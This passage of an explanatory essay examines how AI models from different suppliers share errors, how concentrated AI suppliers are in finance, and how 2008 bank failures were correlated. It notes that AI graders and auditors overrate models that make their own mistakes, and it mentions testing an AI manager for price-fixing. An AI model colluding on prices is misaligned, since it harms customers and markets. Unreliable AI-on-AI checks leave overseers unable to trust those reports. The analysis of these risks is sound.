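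Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend has continued, firms that each choose the best available model may end up with similar flaws, even if they buy from different companies.

Some of this agreement may be harmless, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others and two good students might both choose it. A multiple-choice test also can't show whether two AI managers would make the same bad investment.

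Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so their rejections weren't necessarily errors.

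The employers hired the best people when they used the latest model from each company, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of independence. Among the markets that used AI, employers did worst when they all used one model.

Correlated errors also make it harder for one AI system to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An auditor who used AI to inspect an automated firm could miss mistakes for the same reason, even if the auditor's AI and the firm's AI came from different suppliers.

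### Banks and their AI suppliers

Financial regulators have begun to measure how far firms rely on the same suppliers. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey financial firms about their use of AI. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that matter most to these firms, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they had deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built. Most firms relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances.

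Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article on the same survey. The market for models is also concentrated. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial companies used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These figures add up to more than 100%, so many companies use more than one developer. Those companies might be able to switch if one developer failed, although two models can run in the same data centre.

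The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply of generative AI into hardware, cloud computing, training data, models and the applications customers use. (The board coordinates financial regulators in different countries.) It finds the most concentration in specialised chips. A bank that chose two model developers could still depend on one chip maker it had never dealt with.

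Shared suppliers can cause two different problems. One is an outage, where a service stops and everyone notices. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The firms involved were all run by humans. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many customers then had to repair their machines one at a time.

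A shared misjudgement is harder to notice than an outage because every system seems to be working. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that shared weaknesses in AI models could lead many firms to misprice loans. It also warns that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and then react in the same way under stress, making a shock worse. A second supplier is a good backup in an outage but may be little help with a misjudgement if its model makes the same mistakes.

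Firms that use AI for different tasks can share risks too, according to a European Central Bank paper described in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). One bank might use a model to detect fraud while another uses it to manage investments, and both activities would stop if the supplier stopped operating.

The present danger is probably limited. About 80% of the firms in the British survey used AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, though only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. The Financial Stability Board likewise found little use of generative AI for critical functions in 2025. But it mentions a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price volatility, an early sign of common effects.

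Regulators' oversight is at an early stage. The British Treasury has designated four companies as critical suppliers to the financial system: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Specialist model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, warned that one failure at a supplier with thousands of financial customers could affect the whole system. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI, including managing concentration among suppliers and planning how to keep operating after a disruption (Orrick, 2026). Andrew Bailey, who chairs the board, has also told firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning from empty machines (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

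These measures mostly concern firms that share a supplier. Failures can also arise from how separate firms' agents respond to each other, as happened with trading programs in the Flash Crash. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that no single organisation's controls can address such failures. For example, a bank could test its own agent perfectly and still be affected.

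### How human-run banks failed together in 2008

Human-run firms don't fail independently either. The United States had about 8,500 banks before the financial crisis of 2008. Ten banks failed in the five years before 2008, and 465 failed between 2008 and 2012. If banks had gone on failing independently at the earlier rate, the chance of 30 or more failures in the second period would have been about one in four million.

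One cause was that many bankers, investors and regulators believed house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once. Banks had combined thousands of mortgages into bonds, on the theory that a few borrowers might default but most would keep paying.

Suppose a bond contains 100 risky mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default in a given year, and its investors lose money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss that year is about one in 50 million. Now suppose that 4% of borrowers default in a normal year but 54% do in a housing slump, which happens one year in 50. The average default rate is still 5%, but investors now lose money about once in 50 years, which is a million times as often as if the defaults were independent.

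Banks and investors also shared suppliers of credit ratings. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated most of these bonds, and many buyers relied on the ratings instead of examining the mortgages. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who compared the banks' increasingly similar ways of assessing credit to a monoculture that one bug could destroy.

Firms also had similar incentives. A lender that sold its mortgages had less reason to check whether the borrowers could pay. A cautious bank earned less than its rivals during the boom, so its chief executive had to explain the difference to shareholders. Thousands of separately managed firms therefore took much the same risk, though they shared no base model and mostly had no agreement to do so.

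Human managers can therefore also have a high β, and R(1,000, human) may include much more risk of a large disaster than the calculation with independent firms suggests. But the banks did not all behave alike. Most of the 8,500 survived, and a few investors saw the problem early enough to bet against the mortgage bonds. If copies of one model had managed all the banks and investment funds, they might all have taken the same side of that bet.

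Nobody seems to have measured whether AI managers would make the same mistakes as each other more often than human managers do. The nearest evidence is research by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. Thinking of unusual uses for a brick is very different from assessing a mortgage, but the result suggests that replacing a thousand human managers with a thousand AI systems would reduce the variety of opinions.

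Regulators could at least look for a shared flaw in advance by testing the base model in a simulated housing slump, much as they could test an AI manager for price-fixing. But the test would cover only the dangers its designers thought to include, and in 2006 they might not have included a nationwide fall in house prices.
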